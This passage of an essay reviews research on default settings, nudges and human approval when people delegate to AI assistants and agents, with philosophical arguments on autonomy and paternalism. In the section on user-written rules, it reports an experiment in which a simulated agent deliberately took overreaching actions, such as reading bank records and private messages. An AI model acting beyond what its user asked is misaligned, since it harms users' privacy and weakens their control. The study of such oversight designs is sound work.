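Active choice also works less well when people know less than whoever would otherwise set the default. Carroll and colleagues recommend it for deciding how much to save but not for choosing investment funds. By the same reasoning, an email company could ask users whether they mind sending colleagues replies they haven't read themselves, since users know this better than the company does. Most users are much less able to judge which commands a coding agent can safely run, so a well-chosen default would probably serve them better than a compulsory question.

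These results suggest when each design suits delegation. If users disagree about automatic sending and most keep the default because they never noticed it, π is low and asking them is best. If nearly everyone wants a feature and changing the setting takes real work, opt-out is best. Opt-in is best when most users would rather keep the task, or when a mistaken "yes" does much more harm than a mistaken "no".

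### What people choose when delegation is the question

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they want to hand over a decision. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants' earnings depended on their decisions. Participants could delegate to an AI agent or, in a separate decision, to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

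If people simply distrusted machines, they should have preferred the human agent. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people value making decisions themselves, in which case participants gave up money for something they wanted. But participants may also have thought that the performance figures didn't apply to them, which would have been a mistake. We can't tell which explanation is right from the choice to keep control alone, and the same ambiguity arises with switching costs.

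Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three kinds of AI assistant in bargaining games. Their 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, one with each assistant, in random order. An "advisor" proposed trades that the player could accept or change, a "coach" commented on the player's own proposals, and a "delegate" traded for the player. On each turn, players could also ignore the AI and act alone.

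More participants preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%), yet groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the delegate. In all three games, the AI's proposals created more value than the players' own, but players with the advisor or coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals.

These preferences deserve more weight than opinions about an untried product, because participants had played with all three assistants available. They also weren't obviously mistaken. When some players used the delegate, those who didn't use it earned 21.6% more, so much of the benefit went to other people. Zhu and colleagues describe the evidence that delegating raised a player's own earnings as only suggestive. Players might also have preferred the advisor because they wanted to understand the game or enjoy bargaining, which the score didn't measure.

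*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgements that weren't really theirs, or lead them to act against their values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's words unchanged. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

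In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average. A positive rating records how a user feels at the time, so it may not show whether they would still want to hand over a personal decision after reflection. In some conversations, people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating given before the user sent the message would not reflect that regret.

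Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI. They also distinguish deference from disempowerment, since someone can let another person or a machine decide without holding false beliefs or acting against their own values. By their definition, a user who hates writing condolence letters and is glad to send a good draft is not disempowered. Users who regret deferring are more likely to say so than those who are content, so the examples can't show how common regret is. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

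The experiments suggest that people keep more control than would maximise their earnings, while the ratings suggest that some people are pleased to give control away. This may be partly because both experiments presented delegation as an explicit option, whereas a user who types "what should I say?" may never think of it as handing over a decision. If so, people would keep control when asked about it but give it up when nobody asks, which is when defaults have the most influence. But the tasks were also very different, and no study here compared the two situations directly.

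### An experiment on delegation defaults

None of these three studies randomly assigned people a default level of delegation. Zhu and colleagues varied which assistant was available, not which one people got if they did nothing. An experiment on defaults could use an email assistant and have two stages.

In the first stage, researchers would randomly assign 4,000 new users a default of either approving each reply or sending replies automatically. Within each group, half could change the setting with one click and half would need four steps. To limit the harm, automatic sending could hold each reply for ten minutes and exclude messages to new contacts. After three months, users' settings would give A and B for each level of difficulty, and the assistant's records would show how many replies went out unread. If A were 20% and B were 90% in the four-step groups, the formula would give 67%, with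 a 95% interval of about 62% to 72%. Sampling error would then matter less than unequal rates of acting.

The second stage would try to observe considered preference more directly. Every user would spend two weeks approving replies and two weeks with automatic sending, in random order. They would then see a list of the replies sent and the time they had spent on email under each setting, and choose one setting for the future. Neither would be preselected, and choosing either would take one click.

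Comparing the two stages would test the formula. Suppose 50% of users chose automatic sending at the end. If the formula's 67% was right for the 30% of users who would have made the same choice under either default, then only about 43% of the passive choosers wanted automatic sending. The company would then know that its opt-out default had given most passive choosers the wrong setting, and that users who changed their settings had been a poor guide to what the rest wanted.

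The first default might still influence the final choice. If users who began with automatic sending chose it more often at the end than other users did, even after trying both settings, the default would have changed what they wanted or what they were used to. This would violate the formula's first assumption and mean that companies partly create the preferences they later measure.

The researchers could also estimate π roughly by timing how long users took to change the setting and asking what each would pay to have the other setting for a month. If changing it took 40 seconds and many users who had stayed with the default would have paid $5 for the other setting, most of the apparent switching cost was probably a mistake. Timing would miss the mental effort of deciding, so the true π would be somewhat higher than this estimate.

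Randomizing the order of the two trial periods would help show how settled people's preferences are. Suppose 57% of users chose automatic sending when they had tried it last, and 43% when they had tried it first. The choice of at least 14 in every 100 users would depend on which setting they had used most recently. Those users may have no single considered preference for a default to match, even when they are attentive, informed and face no friction in switching.

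## Designs meant to keep people deciding

Defaults most influence people who never consider the alternative, so an obvious remedy is to make people consider it. Designers can do this in several ways, which differ in how much thought they require and when.

| Design | What the user has to do | When | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice at set-up | Pick a degree of delegation, with none preselected | Once, before the AI starts work | Set-up doesn't finish |
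| Answering before the AI | Give their own answer before seeing the AI's | At every decision | No AI answer appears |
| Plan approval | Check the steps the AI intends to take | Once per task | The AI waits |
| Rules written in advance | Decide which kinds of action the AI may take | At set-up, and again whenever a rule is "ask me" | The AI follows the rules, or waits if the rule is "ask me" |
| Expiring authority | Renew the AI's permission | At fixed intervals | The permission ends |
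| Equally easy way out | Nothing, unless they want to stop | Any time | The AI carries on |

All but the last of these designs interrupt the user. An interruption helps only if the user responds by thinking, but they can instead click through it or hand the decision to the AI so that the interruptions stop.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think about a decision before they can continue. It is usually meant to reduce over-reliance, or following an AI when it is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the answers of 199 people who identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button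 to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, people who faced one of these obstacles picked its ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion at once. They also found the right ingredient more often on those questions (27% compared with 8%), but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. Results did not differ significantly between the three obstacles, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting.

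Overall accuracy was about the same with an obstacle (57%) as without one (56%). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with an obstacle and 72% without. The obstacles therefore seem to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the effects had stayed the same, the obstacles would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points.

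People rated the designs with obstacles as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they were not significantly less willing to use them. The exception was people who enjoy demanding thought, who liked and trusted those designs less even though they gained more from the obstacles than others did.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased their judgements, and three forcing designs did not reduce that bias.

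Students in a university data science course judged AI suggestions more accurately when they had to give written reasons. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students drafted a short research proposal, then each received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four had planted flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. Those who also had to write down why accepted 41% of the flawed ones and 86% of the sound ones. The share of correct decisions therefore rose from 58% to about 72%.

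Students had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, so the extra effort did not favour either choice. This may be why they didn't also reject more good suggestions. But many of the reasons were superficial, and students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. People may tolerate writing eight reasons for a proposal, but few would do it for every email.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

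An AI agent can set out its plan and ask for approval once, which could replace dozens of permission prompts. Claude Code's users were also far more willing to reject plans than commands. But this works only if the user reads the plan and the agent keeps to it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making people examine plans. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, and three of the plans had an error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, and another had to imagine that the plan's most important step had failed. A third group did both, and the rest just clicked "Proceed".

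People who looked for assumptions missed errors less often than those who imagined a failure, but not significantly less often than those who clicked "Proceed". In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who looked for assumptions had lower odds of an accurate review than the "Proceed" group. But the model also reversed the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors, so it may have counted accurate reviews as inaccurate. The published results don't settle whether looking for assumptions is better than clicking "Proceed".

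Participants did not seem to mind the extra questions. Those who had to answer both kinds rated the questions most helpful, but were not measurably more accurate. In separate interviews, only one of 12 people who had tried each kind of question and the plain button preferred the button. Five of the 12 had read the draft before the plan, and three had used the plan only for reference, so a plan that people merely have to approve may get little attention. Ghosh and colleagues did not compare plan approval with approval of each step.

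### Rules written in advance

Rules should save attention because one decision covers many actions. Yan's experiment with a simulated agent compared three designs: approval of every action, automated review, and rules that people set themselves. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, people chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never", with nothing preselected.

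| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the pattern was similar among participants recruited earlier.

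The weaker protection brought no clear gain in task completion or time. The agent completed 94.1% of the required actions when people approved each one, 96.9% with automated review, and a similarly high share with rules. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but writing them took up some of the time saved. The remaining saving of about 13 seconds compared with approving every action could easily be due to chance, though it might grow over weeks of use because people write the rules only once.

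Rules did so little mainly because people mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when asked. Rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. The experiment can't show why, but people who had chosen "ask me first" may have felt they had already protected themselves.

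Private information is the clearest example. None of the required actions involved it, so choosing "never" would have blocked only overreach. Participants didn't know this, and 23 of the 35 chose to be asked. When the agent asked, 15 of them let it read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages.

Some of this overreach may have been welcome. But in 56 cases, a participant had said before the simulated day that an assistant should never take such an action, and was then asked to approve one because their rule was "ask me first". They approved it in 24 of those cases, perhaps because the details gave them good reason to change their minds, or because agreeing was easier. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so this feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

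These rules also required an active choice at set-up, and more than four-fifths of the time people picked the option that postponed the decision. People who are required to answer may therefore decide less about delegation than they did about pension contributions, where each answer set a contribution rate. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one named person, but did not test them.

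### How having to think can lead people to delegate

These designs assume that people who think more about a decision will keep more control over it. *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025) found that the opposite can happen. The study analysed the decisions of 674 people who faced 16 small investment choices, such as $2 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $1. For each, participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice or let a stranger named Pat choose for free. They knew that Pat tended to make the most common choices, but they didn't know what Pat had picked.

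Some participants had already made all the choices once and could keep control just by letting those choices stand. They handed 31% of the decisions to Pat. Others had also chosen before but had to choose again to keep control, and they handed over 46%. People seeing the options for the first time handed over 55%.

Another experiment, with new participants, tested whether people were avoiding the effort of thinking. They let Pat decide 52% of the time when doing so spared them from choosing, and 43% of the time when they had to say what they would choose even if they let Pat decide.

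A prompt that demands thought can therefore lead people to make fewer decisions themselves. Suppose a person keeps a decision if making it is worth more to them than the effort it takes. Each prompt adds effort, but may not make the decision seem more worthwhile. Participants in the forcing experiments had to give an answer, but a programmer who finds prompts tiring can turn them off, so a prompt that improves every decision in a laboratory could still have this effect in a real product.

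The participants who kept the most control had already thought about the options and didn't have to do so again, so the results don't show that thinking itself makes people want to delegate. An AI product could apply this by asking a question once and keeping the answer until the user's circumstances change.

How far a finding about investment menus applies to AI is uncertain. People in the experiment could hand decisions to a person, Pat, or in another version to a random choice, but never to an AI. Even with a random choice, having to think increased the share of decisions people gave up from 21% to 36%, so the effect does not require a delegate with good judgement. The delegate did affect how much people delegated overall, and people were 17 percentage points less likely to hand over a decision when Pat was known for unusual choices.

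The effect probably carries over best to unfamiliar, technical questions, such as which commands a coding agent may run. It should be weaker when people already know what they want to say and care about saying it, as in a letter to a sister. The participants handed over one choice at a time, but an AI user can often hand over all similar decisions by changing one setting. The temptation to do so could be stronger because it avoids much more thinking.

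### Expiring authority and an equally easy way out

When an AI agent's authority expires at regular intervals, users must opt in again to keep delegating. For example, an email assistant might send routine replies for 30 days, then go back to drafting them unless the user renews its permission. This should help people who have forgotten the setting, much as replacing a payment card ends forgotten subscriptions. The AP2 payment rules recommend expiry for shopping agents, but no published experiment appears to have tested it with AI agents.

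If users renewing an assistant's permissions must either reconsider twenty of them or click "renew all", the results from Dykstra and colleagues suggest that many will click the button to avoid thinking. The assistant could instead show five replies it sent without approval, with equally prominent "continue" and "stop" buttons. A five-minute review each month would take an hour a year, far less than answering permission prompts every working day. Expiry can also do harm, for instance if an agent stops paying bills while its user is in hospital, so expiry suits tasks that can wait.

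An equally easy way out lets people stop delegating in no more steps than it took to start. It requires nothing of people who are content, but it also doesn't prompt them to reconsider, so it mainly helps those who already want to stop.

### Which designs preserve a decision

A design keeps users deciding if their answer determines what the AI will do and they have a reason to think before answering. By that standard, an "ask me first" setting often only adds clicks, because it postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to agree. Setting a rule of "never" or "do it automatically" is a real decision, but it can be a poor one if the rule covers too broad a category of actions. Plan approval is promising when the user reads the plan and the agent follows it, though nobody has shown that it works better than approving each step.

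Among these designs, written reasons have the best evidence of improving people's decisions, and they make most sense for a few important choices where the AI is often wrong. Making people answer before they see the AI's suggestion suits similar cases, but with a reliable AI it may lower accuracy overall. For everyday delegation, it seems better to ask a few clear questions at the start, let the answers stand and review them occasionally with examples of what the AI has done. This combination is untested, but it lets people keep a decision without having to reconsider it each time.

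## Whether steering people toward keeping control is legitimate

When a company sets its email assistant to ask before sending a message, it nudges users toward keeping control. Users can switch the prompts off, but many won't, and some who leave them on would be happier without them. Even if the design works as intended, the company needs a reason for steering people instead of letting them delegate as they like. The philosophical debate about nudges has mostly concerned government policies on pensions and food, but its arguments apply to software with some changes.

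### The case for a default that keeps control

Thaler and Sunstein argue that some default is usually unavoidable. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), who favour other methods, agree in *Nudging and Boosting* that "choice architecture is inevitable". On this view, a company might as well pick the setting that does less damage if a user never looks at it.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, doubts that much follows from the fact that some default has to exist. He compares the argument to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, when many old cities grew without a planner. The comparison doesn't fit a software company well, because somebody wrote every one of its settings. It fits a regulator better, because a regulator could leave the default to the companies, and Koralus argues that a liberal government must distinguish between acting and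 leaving things alone. A regulator therefore needs a better reason for requiring assistants to ask first than that there has to be some default. The need for a default also doesn't justify optional additions, such as a prompt that returns after the user has dismissed it.

Keeping control can also keep later options open. Suppose letting an AI send email replies automatically has a 60% chance of making a user 10 units better off and a 40% chance of making her 10 units worse off. Handing over her email for good is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If she could learn which applies by approving replies for a month, losing time worth 1 unit, waiting would be worth 6 − 1 = 5. But if she could learn the same thing by trying automatic sending, and would lose only 0.5 units before stopping if it didn't suit her, trying it would be worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.8. This argument for keeping control is therefore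 strong only when delegation is risky to try or hard to undo.

Koralus makes a longer-term version of this argument. Many employees in Europe and the United States used to have pensions that required little planning, and he thinks this probably left them less able to adapt when reforms made them plan for themselves. He would judge a default partly by how it affects people's ability to learn and adapt. His reading of pension history is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect. People have also given up many skills, such as long division, that few of them miss.

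One person's delegation may also affect others if many people delegate at once. If every councillor uses the same model to summarise residents' letters, a type of complaint that it tends to leave out might reach none of them, whereas a single councillor doing this changes little. Koralus adds that similar models give anyone who wants to manipulate them a bigger target. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis extends this concern to whole societies.

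### The case against

Hausman and Welch object that nudges can bypass people's reasoning. Their 2010 essay, quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), defines autonomy as control over one's own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge that relies on inattention leaves people's options open but reduces this control. They argue that a subliminal television message to brush your teeth could threaten liberty more than a seat belt law, because a driver who grudgingly buckles up has still made the choice herself. Gingerich (2015) reports that the philosopher Jeremy Waldron sees "an element of insult" in Sunstein's approach. Schmidt describes a related objection, that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or bans and therefore harder for citizens to control.

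Hausman and Welch limit their objection to nudges. They accept unavoidable influence, and they are more comfortable with cooling-off periods and required choices, which counteract mistakes without favouring either option. They also compare a nudge with what would have happened without it. These limits help defend an assistant that asks before sending an email. That default relies on inertia to settle how much the user delegates, but it then lets her judge each email. A default of automatic sending would bypass her reasoning about both how much to delegate and whether to send each email. The defence fails if she approves every email without reading it, because the prompts then take up her time without engaging her judgment.

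The economist Robert Sugden and his co-authors object that planners don't know what people really want. Hausman (2022) explains in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that they think Thaler and Sunstein's standard assumes each person has an inner rational agent with settled preferences that errors conceal. But people often form preferences only when they have to choose. A user whose assistant asks before sending may be glad that it does, but she might have been just as glad if it sent automatically. If so, the company can't use her satisfaction to decide which default to set.

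Hausman agrees with this criticism but still defends some nudges, because he thinks planners can rely on rules of thumb about what is usually good for people. A cafeteria can display fruit more prominently than chocolate mousse because fruit is healthier, health is good, and mousse has no generally important advantage over fruit. Anyone who wants mousse can still have it.

This reasoning supports some defaults that keep people in control, but not all of them. If an agent is about to transfer someone's life savings, checking the account number takes only a few seconds and can prevent a serious mistake. Letting an agent send routine email replies unread saves time, which is generally important, and no rule of thumb shows that people should usually give that up.

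People may also have good reasons for not wanting to decide. Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that an institution may be acting paternalistically when it overrides this wish and insists on a choice, which he calls "choice-requiring paternalism". He considers active choice compatible with people's freedom only if they may decline to choose and take a default instead. He thinks that whether to ask people depends largely on how much effort the decision takes and how serious mistakes would be. Someone who turns off approval of her assistant's replies because she is tired of reading them after six months is exercising her freedom.

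The best reply to the argument that people have a right not to choose is that this right protects people who have decided to delegate, but doesn't justify a default that delegates for them. A user who has never seen the setting hasn't made that decision. She also hasn't asked to approve forty emails a day, so her silence doesn't support either default. The right does require the company to make delegation easy to select and to respect the decision of users who select it.

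### Three justifications that people often mix

A company might say that it keeps users in control because they want control, because control is good for them, or because it protects other people. These justifications support different defaults and need different evidence.

| Justification | Default it supports | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own judgment | Whichever setting most users would choose after trying both, with an easy way to change it | Choices by informed users who can switch without effort |
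| The user's long-term interest, as others judge it | Keeping control where delegation tends to harm users later, with an easy way to delegate | Lasting harm, such as lost money or skills, that keeping control would prevent |
| Protection of third parties or collective self-government | Keeping control even where users would rather delegate, and sometimes a rule with no opt-out | Harm to others that keeping control would reduce by enough to justify the burden |

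Users' own judgment doesn't necessarily favour control. If most people preferred automatic sending after trying both settings, their judgment would support making it the default. A company that still kept the prompts because they were "good for users" would have changed its argument, and it would need evidence of harm that users hadn't recognised.

Sunstein also distinguishes nudges that help the person choosing from those that protect others, such as automatic enrolment in green energy. Users' preferences can't settle whether a default meant to protect others is justified, because other people bear the harm. As with a coding agent's permission prompts, approving each email is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to justify the time it takes, but with email the sender spends the time and the recipients get the benefit.

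Collective self-government is the hardest of these aims to support with evidence, because harm to it might appear only after millions of people have delegated. A default is also a weak remedy, because people have good reason to switch away from one that keeps them in control if delegation gives each of them an advantage at work while the damage is spread across society. A serious collective harm might therefore justify a binding rule, but that would require a much stronger case than a default does.

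The justification also affects who may decide. A company can test what its users prefer, but it has no special authority to decide how much delegation a democracy can tolerate. In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) argues that citizens can use nudges to overcome shared weaknesses if an elected government adopts the nudges under democratic control. He suggests protecting people who object by making nudges transparent and easy to resist. These safeguards address some of the concern about uncontrolled power, but users can't vote out a software company's managers.

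### Testing the arguments on three designs

Four questions help to decide whether a particular design is legitimate:

- **Openness:** Can people see the design and find out why it is there?
- **Ease of exit:** Can they leave it without much effort?
- **Agreement with the user's own aims:** Does it help them do what they want to do?
- **Fair burden:** Do the people who bear the cost also benefit, or have some other good reason to bear it?

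An email assistant that asks before sending does well on openness because every prompt reveals the setting, and it passes the test of exit if the prompt includes a button to stop asking. The design probably suits the initial aims of many users, since the students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted to confirm irreversible actions that others would see. But it burdens people very unequally. At 5 seconds per prompt, someone who sends forty emails a day spends about 12 hours answering prompts over 220 working days, while someone who sends two a day spends 37 minutes. The burden is even greater for people who find each click physically difficult.

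Asking users to approve an AI's actions is a reasonable default, but not one to press on users who have turned it off. A company may also prefer prompts because they let it blame the user who clicked "approve" when something goes wrong. If users can't realistically review what they approve, the default makes them responsible for actions they have little control over.

**A clinician's tool that hides the AI's draft at first** needs to be justified mainly by the patient's interests. A doctor might prefer to see the draft immediately, but her preference counts for less when someone else could receive the wrong advice. Hausman and Welch's objection is fairly weak here, because hiding the draft gives the doctor time to form her own view, much as a cooling-off period does, without pushing her toward any particular advice.

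Whether doctors should be able to skip answering first is more complicated. If a doctor can reveal the draft immediately with one click, the design is a gentle nudge, but she may click whenever she is busy. A hospital could remove the option if it had good evidence that answering first protected patients. The evidence on such designs is mixed, so the hospital would need to compare the replies patients actually receive with and without the option, including any delays. It should also give doctors time for the extra step so that it doesn't cut into their breaks or their attention to other patients.

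A company that makes an agent's authority lapse each month can't justify the interruption by arguing that some default is unavoidable, because it could let permission continue indefinitely. Some users will do nothing under either design, so the better one depends on whether more harm comes from forgotten agents that keep running or from agents that stop when their authority lapses.

Expiry is transparent if the agent warns the user a week ahead and lists what will stop. It fits her aims if she wants a regular review, but not if she delegated her bills so that she would never have to think about them. Renewing could be hardest for people who are ill or caring for someone, who may also depend most on the agent. Letting users choose a longer term, or name someone who can renew for them, would help. Compulsory expiry might be justified if an agent could seriously harm strangers, but it would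 be hard to defend against Sunstein's objection for an agent that only reorders printer ink.

### Building competence instead

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose another way to help people, which they call boosts. A boost improves a person's competence to make a decision, while a typical nudge changes the setting in which they make it. One example is teaching people to understand medical risks as counts, such as 3 in 200, instead of percentages. For an AI drafting tool, a boost might involve telling users that 12 of 100 recent drafts had mistakes, mostly in names and dates. Users could then decide which drafts to check, or whether to use the tool.

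Boosts require people's cooperation, so they have to be visible and people can decline them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff therefore think boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do. They also suggest telling the two apart by removing the intervention and checking whether its effect lasts. Suppose an assistant asks users to approve emails for three months, then stops asking. If users still choose to review their riskiest emails, the prompts may have taught them something. If they go back to reviewing none, the prompts were only a nudge.

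Bovens doubts that boosts are always morally better. His example is an infographic about breast cancer screening. Of every 200 women, three die of breast cancer with screening and four without it, but screening leads three more to have unnecessary treatment. The infographic helps people understand the choice, but it may lead some to decline screening that would have saved them. He suggests that health officials might accept slightly less understanding to save more lives. By the same reasoning, a vivid lesson about AI mistakes could put people off a tool that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

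He also cites the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein, who argue that efforts to improve individual choices can distract from changing the systems around them. For example, a company could offer a course on safe delegation while keeping a default that gives its agent access to every file. Boosts also tend to fail to reach the people whom defaults influence most, since someone who has never opened the settings page is unlikely to take a lesson about it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that boosts and nudges can complement each other. A careful default with optional training would help both the people who take the training and those who never open the settings page.

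### When good guidance weakens self-direction

An AI system might guide people well and still leave them less able to direct their own lives. In the dilemma Koralus describes, people may come to need AI to cope with the number and difficulty of their decisions, but using it may lead them to live by priorities that aren't their own, which he calls "autocomplete for life". He argues that people partly discover their values by making decisions. A person who lets an assistant choose her jobs, friends and holidays might be satisfied with each choice but never find out what she cares about.

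Schubert (2015) uses "agency" to mean a person's capacity to make herself into an agent, which he says takes a lifetime. On this view, good outcomes can't fully make up for decisions that the person never took part in. Hausman (2018) thinks it is obvious that people often judge badly when they try to benefit themselves, which is a reason to resist this conclusion. Someone whose own choices keep her in debt may gain more freedom from good financial guidance than she loses by following it. This reply is persuasive for decisions that are mainly a means to something else, such as picking a savings account. It is weaker for choosing a career or ending a friendship, where working out what one wants is a large part of the decision.

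Koralus proposes an assistant that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, asking questions that help people reach a view they can defend. His standard is whether a judgment would survive the relevant questions if the person considered them. For example, someone in a hurry might usually order fish and vegetables, which she would also choose after careful thought. A banner advertising the most popular dish could make her worry about missing out and order something she wouldn't choose on reflection. This standard may partly answer Sugden, because it depends on how well a judgment stands up to questions, not on a hidden set of true preferences. However, somebody still has to decide which questions are relevant.

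The main weakness of a questioning assistant is that its questions can manipulate people. Koralus admits they can, so he wants users to control their own assistants and to be able to choose between competing ones. Constant questions would also be tiring and could lead people to delegate more. Koralus doesn't test his proposal against an assistant that simply gives good advice.

But Koralus doesn't want people to deliberate about everything. He gives the example of stocking a fridge with care, so that whatever you take from it later is likely to be a choice you would stand by. Bovens similarly argues that a person who asks her spouse to plan healthy meals is still acting autonomously, because she gave permission for the nudge. An email assistant could likewise ask a user, when she first turns on automatic sending, which replies she would still want to see, such as those to her family or those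 that commit her to spending money. Most of her email would then go out unread, under a default she had set herself.
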